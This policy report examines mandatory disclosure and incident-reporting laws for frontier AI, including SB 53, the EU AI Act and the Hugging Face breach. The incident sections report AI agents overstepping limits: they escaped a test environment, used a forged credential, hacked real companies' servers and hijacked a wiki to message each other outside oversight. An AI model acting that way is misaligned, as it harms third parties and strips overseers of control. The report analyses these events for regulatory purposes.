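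A legal mandate can make companies disclose what they would otherwise withhold, but it also creates new incentives. When information is costly to gather, a company that must publish whatever it finds has a reason to look less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to disclose them all. SB 53 gives AI developers the same reason to test less, and limits this only by holding them to the testing they promise in their frameworks. A mandate that covers only one aspect of quality can also lead companies to put less effort into the others, and SB 53 covers a narrow set of extreme harms.

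### Restaurants, factories, hospitals and mines

Restaurant hygiene grades were for years the standard example of successful disclosure. In 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County began displaying letter grades from official inspections in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) compared hospital admissions for foodborne illness in the county with those in the rest of California and estimated that the grades had reduced admissions by 20%. Inspection scores rose, and restaurants' revenue came to depend more on their hygiene.

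The health result has not held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader repeated the analysis in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital data and data on illnesses that doctors must report by law. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began, so hospital admissions there would have fallen anyway. The same method also produced equally large "effects" in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading.

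Ho had already examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places for *Fudging the Nudge* (2012). Almost every restaurant in San Diego had an A. In New York, a good score did little to predict how clean a restaurant would be at its next inspection. Diners could see and understand the letter grade, but it was a poor measure of cleanliness. Ho later served as a senior adviser to Bommasani and colleagues, whose report likewise warns against relying on disclosure alone.

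The US Toxics Release Inventory has a stronger record, although it also has a measurement problem. Since the late 1980s, factories have had to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, but the reporting rule doesn't limit the amount. In *Pollution as News*, James Hamilton (1995) found that publicly traded companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Over the following decade, reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by almost half.

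Researchers can't easily tell how much of that fall the inventory caused, because Congress also tightened air pollution law in 1990, and every large factory had to report, which left no good comparison group. The factories also supplied their own figures. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always appear in the air. The inventory was powerful because reporters and investors could rank companies by a single number, the pounds of chemical released, but this also gave companies a reason to lower the number by whatever means were cheapest.

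Hospital report cards show how such a number can hurt people. Around 1990, New York State began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery, first by hospital and then by surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Edward Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* that the adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. The study had no comparison group, and the adjustment relied on hospitals' own records of how ill their patients were.

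Surgeons could also lower their published death rate by turning away the sickest patients. Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein (1996) surveyed doctors in Pennsylvania, which published similar figures, and 63% of the heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. *Is More Information Better?* (David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere. It found that bypass operations had shifted toward healthier patients, spending had gone up, and sicker patients had worse outcomes. The published figures also helped match patients to suitable hospitals, but their net effect during the period studied was harmful.

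AI developers have an easier way to improve their published results, because they choose the tests. Under SB 53, a developer can report truthfully on an assessment it expects its model to pass and leave a harder one out of its framework.

The best-designed of these studies concerns coal and other mines. In 2010, after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners, Congress required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety violations in their financial reports. The violations were already on a government website. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not file such reports. Safety citations fell about 11% and injuries about 13% relative to the other mines, while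 labor productivity fell slightly.

The facts about these mines were already public. The law put them into a document that investors already read and that executives must sign. The facts came from government inspectors, so mine owners could not easily rewrite them.

### When disclosure works

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared 18 disclosure programs and concluded that the successful ones fit into what people already do. Readers must find the information useful and understandable, and have it when they make a decision. Their decisions must matter to the company, which must notice the reaction and be able to reduce the risk. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window reaches diners when they are choosing where to eat. An accurate and complete report can still have no effect if it is on a government website that nobody visits.

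Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, argue that disclosure laws rarely meet such conditions and that legislators should mostly stop writing them. For disclosure to work, legislators have to choose the right facts, companies have to present them well, and readers have to find, understand and use them. Each step fails so often, they think, that disclosure seldom succeeds. Simplifying the documents does not help much in their view, because the decisions are complicated. People also face so many disclosures that reading them all would be irrational. Legislators keep passing disclosure laws, they argue, because such laws seem to address a problem without costing the government much or provoking much opposition.

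The two books disagree less than their titles suggest. Ben-Shahar and Schneider write mainly about ordinary people making unfamiliar choices, such as borrowers given a mortgage contract or patients given a consent form. Their argument shows that we can't expect chatbot users to read a system card before asking a routine question. It is much weaker against documents meant for analysts, officials and reporters, who read such things for a living. Their point about legislators does apply to frontier AI, where Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 but signed a law requiring companies to publish information.

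### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

The closest precedent in AI is Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023. It covers automated employment decision tools, which are software that scores or ranks job applicants. *Null Compliance* describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

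The audit compares how often the tool passes applicants of different sexes and races. If it passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. Federal regulators of employment discrimination have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look more closely. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to use a tool with a ratio of 0.4 if the employer publishes the figure.

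Few employers published an audit report or a notice to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in the autumn of 2023 and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The true figures may be somewhat different, because the sample leaned toward employers that recruit Cornell graduates and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

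Nobody could tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives that score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers with identical software can have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring processes. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, have decided that its tool isn't covered, or be hiding a bad result. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

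The employers' answers fit this explanation. Consumer Reports, a product-testing nonprofit that was a partner in the study, wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, because of the law. The law did change that employer's conduct, though nobody knows whether the human recruiters who do the work instead are any fairer.

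The published audits looked suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to post it. The researchers also knew of one employer that posted ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took the report down, for reasons they could not establish.

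Employers had a sound financial reason to hide a bad audit. At $1,500 a day, the fine for posting nothing could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a federal discrimination case that costs far more. In unraveling terms, the employers with good results disclosed and the rest stayed silent. Their silence didn't reveal a bad audit, because employers with nothing to disclose were silent too.

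Even applicants who looked for the documents struggled to find and use them. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages when they failed to find a notice and 19 when they failed to find an audit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the disclosures. An audit showed how the software treated different groups but not how the company's human recruiters did, so applicants couldn't compare the two. The city's rules also left auditors to work out how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

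Enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection might have made up for some of this. But the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the test complaints that the Comptroller's staff phoned in to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

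The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations involving the auditors' independence, the quality of the audits and their data, and public posting. City staff had made little use of their own investigation procedures or of the technical experts in another city office. Timko and Schmidt explain that the department had taken the 32 names from lists of companies that had already published audits. The check therefore covered only employers that had made some effort to comply and missed any that had posted nothing.

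*Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed and that the department rarely tried it. The department said that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though the way the law works made such evidence unlikely to turn up. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, but declined to look into why it got so few complaints or to search for violations without a complaint.

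The city has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Hoodline (2026) reports on a City Council bill that would create an AI oversight office inside the department to take complaints. Neither change would affect the definition that lets employers decide whether the law covers them. *Null Compliance* recommends that such a law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the score. It also recommends that employers send their audits to one public database in a standard format.

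### How the frontier AI laws compare

The frontier AI laws avoid the worst flaw of Local Law 144. SB 53's thresholds depend on computation and revenue, so a developer can't escape the law by describing its decisions differently. The companies above those thresholds are few and well known, so journalists would notice within days if one published no framework. Coverage is uncertain mainly for newer companies, because outsiders often have to estimate how much computation went into a model.

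The same uncertainty applies to what a report contains. An outsider can confirm that a report exists, but often can't confirm that it should have included more. This was the case with OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which had no section on loss of control.

A developer with bad test results faces much the same choice as an employer with a bad audit, because honestly reporting that a model is dangerous could help someone suing over harm it caused. SB 53 bans misleading statements, which makes it riskier to hide bad results but doesn't make it riskier to skip the test.

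AI developers are well able to react in the way Fung, Graham and Weil consider essential, by noticing criticism and changing their products. It is harder to find readers who both understand the documents and can make a developer care.

| Reader | Reason to care about catastrophic risk | Ability to judge the documents | Power over the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Weak, when strangers bear the harm | Low, except for governments and some large firms | Can switch to a competitor |
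| Investors | Limited to the money they could lose | Low without comparable figures | Can sell shares or press managers |
| Insurers | Strong, if their policies cover the harm | Could be high, but past losses offer little guidance | Can raise prices or refuse cover |
| Journalists and watchdog groups | Strong | Good when the wording is precise | Can embarrass a company and alert officials |
| Regulators | Strong, as part of their duties | Depends on staff and access | Can investigate and seek fines |

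Investors responded to pollution figures and mine-safety records, which is the best reason to hope that they will respond to AI disclosures. But those disclosures contained counts that investors could compare across companies, and the mine records appeared in financial reports. SB 53 requires companies to post long documents on their websites, with no common scale for comparing them. Its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large, so a single violation would barely affect a company's valuation. Shareholders also can't lose more than they invested, so they have too little reason to worry about damage beyond the company's value.

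Insurers have a better motive, because they pay when a covered disaster happens. They have also used published information to press for higher standards before. American fire insurers set up a bureau in 1894 to test electrical fittings and publish the results, and it became Underwriters Laboratories. Dranove and Jin note that many health insurers refuse to pay for treatment at hospitals that lack accreditation. But house fires were common enough for insurers to learn which fittings caused them, and there is no such history for AI catastrophes of the kind SB 53 describes. None of the four frontier laws requires developers to carry insurance, so an insurer that dislikes a developer's framework may have no policy with that developer to cancel.

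Journalists and watchdog groups have so far made the most visible use of the documents, as in the Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI. They have the routine that Fung, Graham and Weil look for, since a watchdog group's job is to check each new model against the company's promises. But they depend on precise wording and can't demand the test results that would settle a dispute.

Regulators can demand full documents from developers. The AI Office already receives them under the EU Code of Practice, while California's Attorney General mostly starts from public web pages. New York City's officials also started from published audits, and they found only one of at least 17 potential violations among 32 companies.

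## Reporting dangerous incidents to the government

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents had been in force for six months, but California officials said the break-in did not meet its threshold. OpenAI has since published a timeline detailed enough to check the incident against each law and see which words decide whether a company must report it.

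### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could find and exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The other was a more capable research model that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards so that the test would show their full ability, and it relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The models guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers and went to get them.

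Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own network.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. "Agents" are models that can use software tools and act over many steps.

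| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission during training | An internal OpenAI team that observed some instances |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | OpenAI's security responders |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, shuts it down, makes repairs and resumes testing | OpenAI, and from 6 July the company that makes the service's software |
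| 8 July | Agents find another way onto the internet | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise part of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, which detects and stops an intruder |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent broke in | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, traces it and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
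| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first account | Everyone |

OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Two employees may also have warned executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The employees said executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule.

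Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that, as early as May, the agents had taken over user accounts on Hugging Face and looked for flaws in the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting agents' use of Hugging Face accounts on 26 May to the July break-in.

OpenAI informed Hugging Face, the public and the EU's AI Office, but what it told the American government is less clear. Hugging Face said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but the FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had also contacted the bureau. Although no law required it to, OpenAI later let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the models' behavior and publish their own findings.

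### Four events that count in California

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, in a way that "results in death or bodily injury".
2. There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
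4. A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The break-in injured nobody, so it could not count as a theft of weights or a loss of control under these definitions, though it otherwise fits "loss of control" almost perfectly. The statute sets no minimum severity for the injury. A developer would have to report an escaped model that caused one person to break a wrist, but not one that took over another company's servers and hurt no one.

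OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escaped their developer's control, both of which SB 53 lists under catastrophic risk. But on the natural reading, such a risk has not "materialized" until it causes harm on the scale of the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and copying four code repositories falls far short of that.

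That leaves deception, which does not require a victim. Whether this incident qualifies could be argued either way. The agents got around OpenAI's controls and at one stage used a forged credential. But OpenAI describes them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and bypassing controls to get the answers is not necessarily deception.

The exception for evaluations helps OpenAI less than it first appears to. It covers an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer, but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. A strict reading would not cover an escape that the testers neither wanted nor expected, though a loose one would cover almost anything a model does during a security test. The first episodes in May fall outside the exception on either reading, because they began in training runs. In one, an agent was trying to complete a spreadsheet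 and could not open the files it needed.

Whether the incident showed "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a matter of judgment. OpenAI called it unprecedented and wrote that it showed capabilities at work in real systems that had previously been seen only in tests. That is evidence of a greater risk from autonomous cyberattacks, but people can reasonably disagree about whether it is evidence of a greater risk of a billion-dollar attack. The developer makes this judgment first, and if it decides that the incident did not meet the standard, the state may never learn that there was a judgment to make.

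Pho reports that the state said the incident fell short of the threshold. The law's text clearly supports that conclusion for three of the four events but leaves room for doubt about the fourth, deception. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), a survey of the year's escapes for the Center for European Policy Analysis, finds that none has clearly met California's definition.

The main model was unreleased, but that made no difference in California. SB 53 covers a frontier model whether or not anyone outside the company can use it, and Cal OES's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use. Legislators evidently expected incidents inside companies, but they required companies to report most of them only if someone was injured.

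### What a deadline would have changed

SB 53 usually gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. Neither that deadline nor the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would have sped up the July disclosure, because OpenAI went public one day after it connected its models to the break-in. If the laws had required reports of any model that escaped its test environment, a 72-hour report on the events of 26 May would have been due on 29 May, and a 15-day report on 10 June, a month before the agents compromised Hugging Face. The choice of deadline matters more for the alert on 27 June, because a 72-hour report would have been due on 30 June and a 15-day report on 12 July, in the middle of the intrusion.

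SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to stop a test, so an early report might not have changed what the state did. It could still have changed what OpenAI did, because someone would have had to write down what the agents had done, and a senior person would probably have read the report before it went to a government agency. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' improvised message board or see why the agents' communications mattered, although another team had noticed the board in May.

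### New York and Illinois

Fischer and Presta note that both states adopted essentially California's definition. The same event would therefore probably go unreported there too, despite the shorter reporting deadline.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, had a broader definition. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It did not require an injury and had no exception for evaluations. The behavior of OpenAI's agents would have been much more likely to meet that test, although a company could still have disputed how much the risk had increased. New York dropped the wording when it adopted California's text in March 2026, four months before the break-in.

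### The European definition

The EU AI Act also defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of obligations to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta doubt that the break-in fits any of these. A company that hosts AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure, and the property damage may not have been serious enough.

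The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, fills part of this gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out its deadlines:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

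Under the Code, a break-in is therefore enough to require a report, even if nobody is hurt. The Commission's guidance also counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that it is not binding. A developer that has not signed the Code could argue that only the Act's own list applies to it.

There is also a dispute over which models the duty covers. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawyers and legislators are unsure how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. The research model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face breach was never on the market. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that the reporting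 rules may not cover it. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the event probably falls outside them. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies can't assume the models they keep in-house are outside the Act.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. This one involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the research model. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association for small technology companies, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol was available in Europe and that its provider therefore had reporting duties. If the research model had acted alone, Hugging Face would have suffered much the same damage, but OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report the incident to the AI Office.

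It can be unclear when a company must report an incident that causes no obvious damage. In another OpenAI incident, in spring 2026, the company's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, posting about 18,000 times in two months. They stole nothing. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that no deadline in the Code clearly applies to a model that misbehaves without measurable harm. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the episode. The Next Web reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed, without giving a date, that it did, while Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) states that it did not.

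Euractiv also reports that OpenAI filed nothing about a third case, in which outside researchers found that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May. OpenAI said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting its duty narrowly and reporting only the worst cases. That interpretation could be correct, given how the Act defines a serious incident.

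When a report is due, the EU requires far more information than California. SB 53's form needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use. Under the Code, a developer's first report must cover the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence, the developer's response and any recommendations to the authorities. The developer must update the report every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then send a final version with a root cause analysis within 60 days. The AI Office can also object to a report. According to Fischer and Presta, it judged OpenAI's disclosure on Hugging Face insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the office's investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

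### Other American rules

No federal law requires AI companies in general to report dangerous behavior by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a Reuters explainer, reviews other rules that might apply. One requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. This rule will cover more of the industry as AI companies go public, which Anthropic applied to do in October 2026. But investors may not care about a model's escape that costs the developer little, even if it reveals a lot about the model.

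All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. But according to Fischer and Presta, most of the reported attacks by escaped agents exposed no such information. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for misleading consumers about safety, but this power doesn't require anyone to report an incident. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company that sees alarming behavior in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it.

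| Rule | Does it cover the Hugging Face incident? | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, according to the state; arguable under the deception provision | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Cal OES; an appropriate authority such as the police for 24-hour reports |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Probably not, as the definition is essentially the same | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | State authorities; in New York, the new office in the Department of Financial Services |
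| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, according to Bastians and Herbosch; probably not, according to Küsters | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Federal securities rules | Only if a public company considers it material | 4 business days after that decision | Investors, through a public filing |
| State data-breach laws | Only if it exposes certain personal information | Varies by state | The people affected and, in some states, a regulator |

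The White House began asking for more in the autumn. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form had found the real one on a State Department website. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately and assigned a senior Pentagon official to design a process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

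### Harm done or harm narrowly avoided

All these disputes come from defining an incident mainly by the damage it causes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) divides incidents into harm events, which hurt someone or something in the real world, and near misses, which could have but did not. SB 53 mostly covers harm events. The exception is its provision on deception, which the state did not apply to the best-known case of the year.

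Near misses are valuable because they are much more common than events that cause harm. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that they occur 300 times as often, and hospital studies in which fewer than 1% of safety events caused serious injury. These ratios come from other fields, and nobody knows the figure for AI. But if it is similar, a regulator that receives only reports of harm sees a tiny and unusual part of the evidence. It also gets that evidence too late to prevent the first disaster of a given kind.

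GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) therefore recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents in training, testing and internal use. Covering training, testing and internal use is as important as covering near misses. Earlier proposals often assumed that the danger begins when a company releases a model. For example, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compares AI with aviation and nuclear power and calls for mandatory reporting, but only after deployment.

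The federal AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, has a similar gap. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason to pass it. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill was drafted before the incident was disclosed and would require reports only of listed events that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The bill might therefore not cover the Hugging Face incident.

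There is a sensible reason for such exceptions. Developers run tests to see models misbehave, and a law that made every bad result reportable would punish the companies that test most thoroughly. A model that lies in a simulated office has not endangered anyone. This justifies exempting what happens inside the test, but not a case where a model leaves the test and breaks into a real company.

### Too few reports or too many

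A broad definition gives the regulator more reports to examine. Suppose AI caused two harm events a year and 600 near misses, in line with the 300-to-1 estimate. If one analyst needed two weeks to examine each near miss, all 600 would take 1,200 working weeks. The unit of the AI Office that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in the summer of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. At 45 weeks each, they have 1,620 working weeks a year, so near misses would take up about three-quarters of their time. Under a harm-only rule, the unit would receive only two reports a year and have no way of knowing about the near misses.

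Officials could take a one-page notice of each near miss and look closely at only a few. GovAI would reserve independent investigation for sufficiently serious cases. But it is hard to write a threshold that companies apply consistently. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observes that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents count. It sees the same problem in the phrase "critical safety incident".

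SB 53's deception provision is hard to apply partly because it requires a company to estimate a change in the risk of catastrophe. A test based on an observable fact would be easier, such as whether a model gained access to an outside system that its developer had not authorized it to use. The Hugging Face, German wiki and visa form cases would probably all qualify. So would many trivial ones, such as an agent opening a forbidden web page, and the law would need to let companies report those in bulk.

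Better definitions of a reportable incident don't help if the developer doesn't notice the incident. Outside researchers discovered the wiki episode, and Hugging Face detected the July intruder before OpenAI did. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model it used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). GovAI therefore also wants developers to preserve specified data and make their agents easier to identify. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, so a victim doesn't have to wait for the developer, but the incident still has to meet the same definition.

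### How aviation collects near misses

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected reports of near misses in American aviation since 1976. Each year, pilots, air traffic controllers and others send in around 100,000 reports, about 80 for each of the roughly 1,200 civil aviation accidents. Most of those accidents involve small private aircraft.

People report their honest mistakes because doing so protects them. The reports go to NASA, which can't punish pilots, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. According to TinyFish, which compares the system with SAFE, a scheme the AI industry has set up, NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter and keeps no copy. The FAA waives fines for unintentional violations that the person reports within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or repeat offenders.

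The AI laws offer little protection to companies that report incidents. Cal OES can choose to share the reports it receives with other parts of government, and SB 53 does not reduce fines for companies that report early. In Europe, the AI Office both receives reports and enforces the law, though the Commission states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. SAFE has no independent recipient and no protection from fines, and according to TinyFish it had not yet carried out its plan to remove identities. GovAI suggests trying a *safe harbor*, a promise of lighter treatment for companies that report early and candidly.

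Aviation's reporting system would only partly suit AI companies. It can keep pilots anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of them. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so people would soon work out which one had filed an anonymous report that a model escaped during a cybersecurity test. Pilots also report on themselves, but an AI company's report passes through managers and lawyers who have to think about the share price or the next funding round. A closer equivalent would let individual engineers report a near miss without their employer's approval. With a safe harbor, a company could also try to escape punishment for a reckless test by reporting it promptly, a risk that aviation limits with its exclusions.

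### Who gets to read the reports

Californians will see only an anonymized yearly summary of the incident reports, and GovAI notes that the EU does not require developers to share lessons with one another routinely. Confidentiality encourages companies to include embarrassing details and keeps useful details from attackers. But other developers run similar tests with similar software, and they can't fix weaknesses they don't know about. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

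A pilot writing for CircleID proposes the rule "reports confidential, lessons public", with narrow exceptions. The company involved could not decide alone whether publication is safe. Accident investigators work in a similar way. The rule would also help legislators such as Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, who complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

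Voluntary disclosure by companies has been uneven. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then sent the notice to a general public inbox, as Fischer and Presta recount. OpenAI apologized to Australia and said it should have shared preliminary findings earlier. Google waited nearly two months to say publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

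### Confidential summaries of internal use

SB 53 has one reporting channel that does not depend on an incident. Large developers send Cal OES confidential summaries of the risks of using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells Cal OES in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule.

This is the only part of the law through which California might have learned about the agents before July. A summary covering April to June could have mentioned that models in training had reached the internet without permission and that a monitoring tool had raised an alarm. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's summary did. The law requires companies to summarize their assessments, so a company can lawfully leave out an event that nobody has assessed. If the team that saw the agents online in May never told the people who assess catastrophic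 risk, those people would have had nothing to write about the incident.

Developers also send the summaries on a schedule, so an event in the first week of a quarter can be three months old when Cal OES reads about it. The summaries are better for showing trends, such as models getting around controls more often from one quarter to the next. To spot these trends, the state would need staff who can compare the documents, and developers would have to describe the same things each time. SB 53 prescribes no format for the summaries, though an official could at least check one against what the company promised to assess in its published framework.

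## Which employees are protected and what they may report

Employees are often the first to learn that an AI model is dangerous, but most whistleblower laws would not protect them for reporting it. These laws generally cover reports of illegal acts, and a company that releases a model that can help someone make a pathogen may not be breaking any law. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Other federal laws protect private-sector workers who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most states protect only reports of legal violations.

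### The OpenAI exit agreements

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he had to sign a lifelong *non-disparagement agreement*, a promise not to criticize the company, to keep nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. He refused. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but Sayidali and colleagues write that the law had offered him little protection.

William Saunders, who had left OpenAI that February, described the same agreement at a US Senate hearing in September. According to the San Francisco Public Press, he testified that employees who didn't sign would lose all their equity, and that those who did could not criticize the company or tell anyone they had signed. The secrecy made legislators unlikely to hear of the practice, so it was hard for them to object to it.

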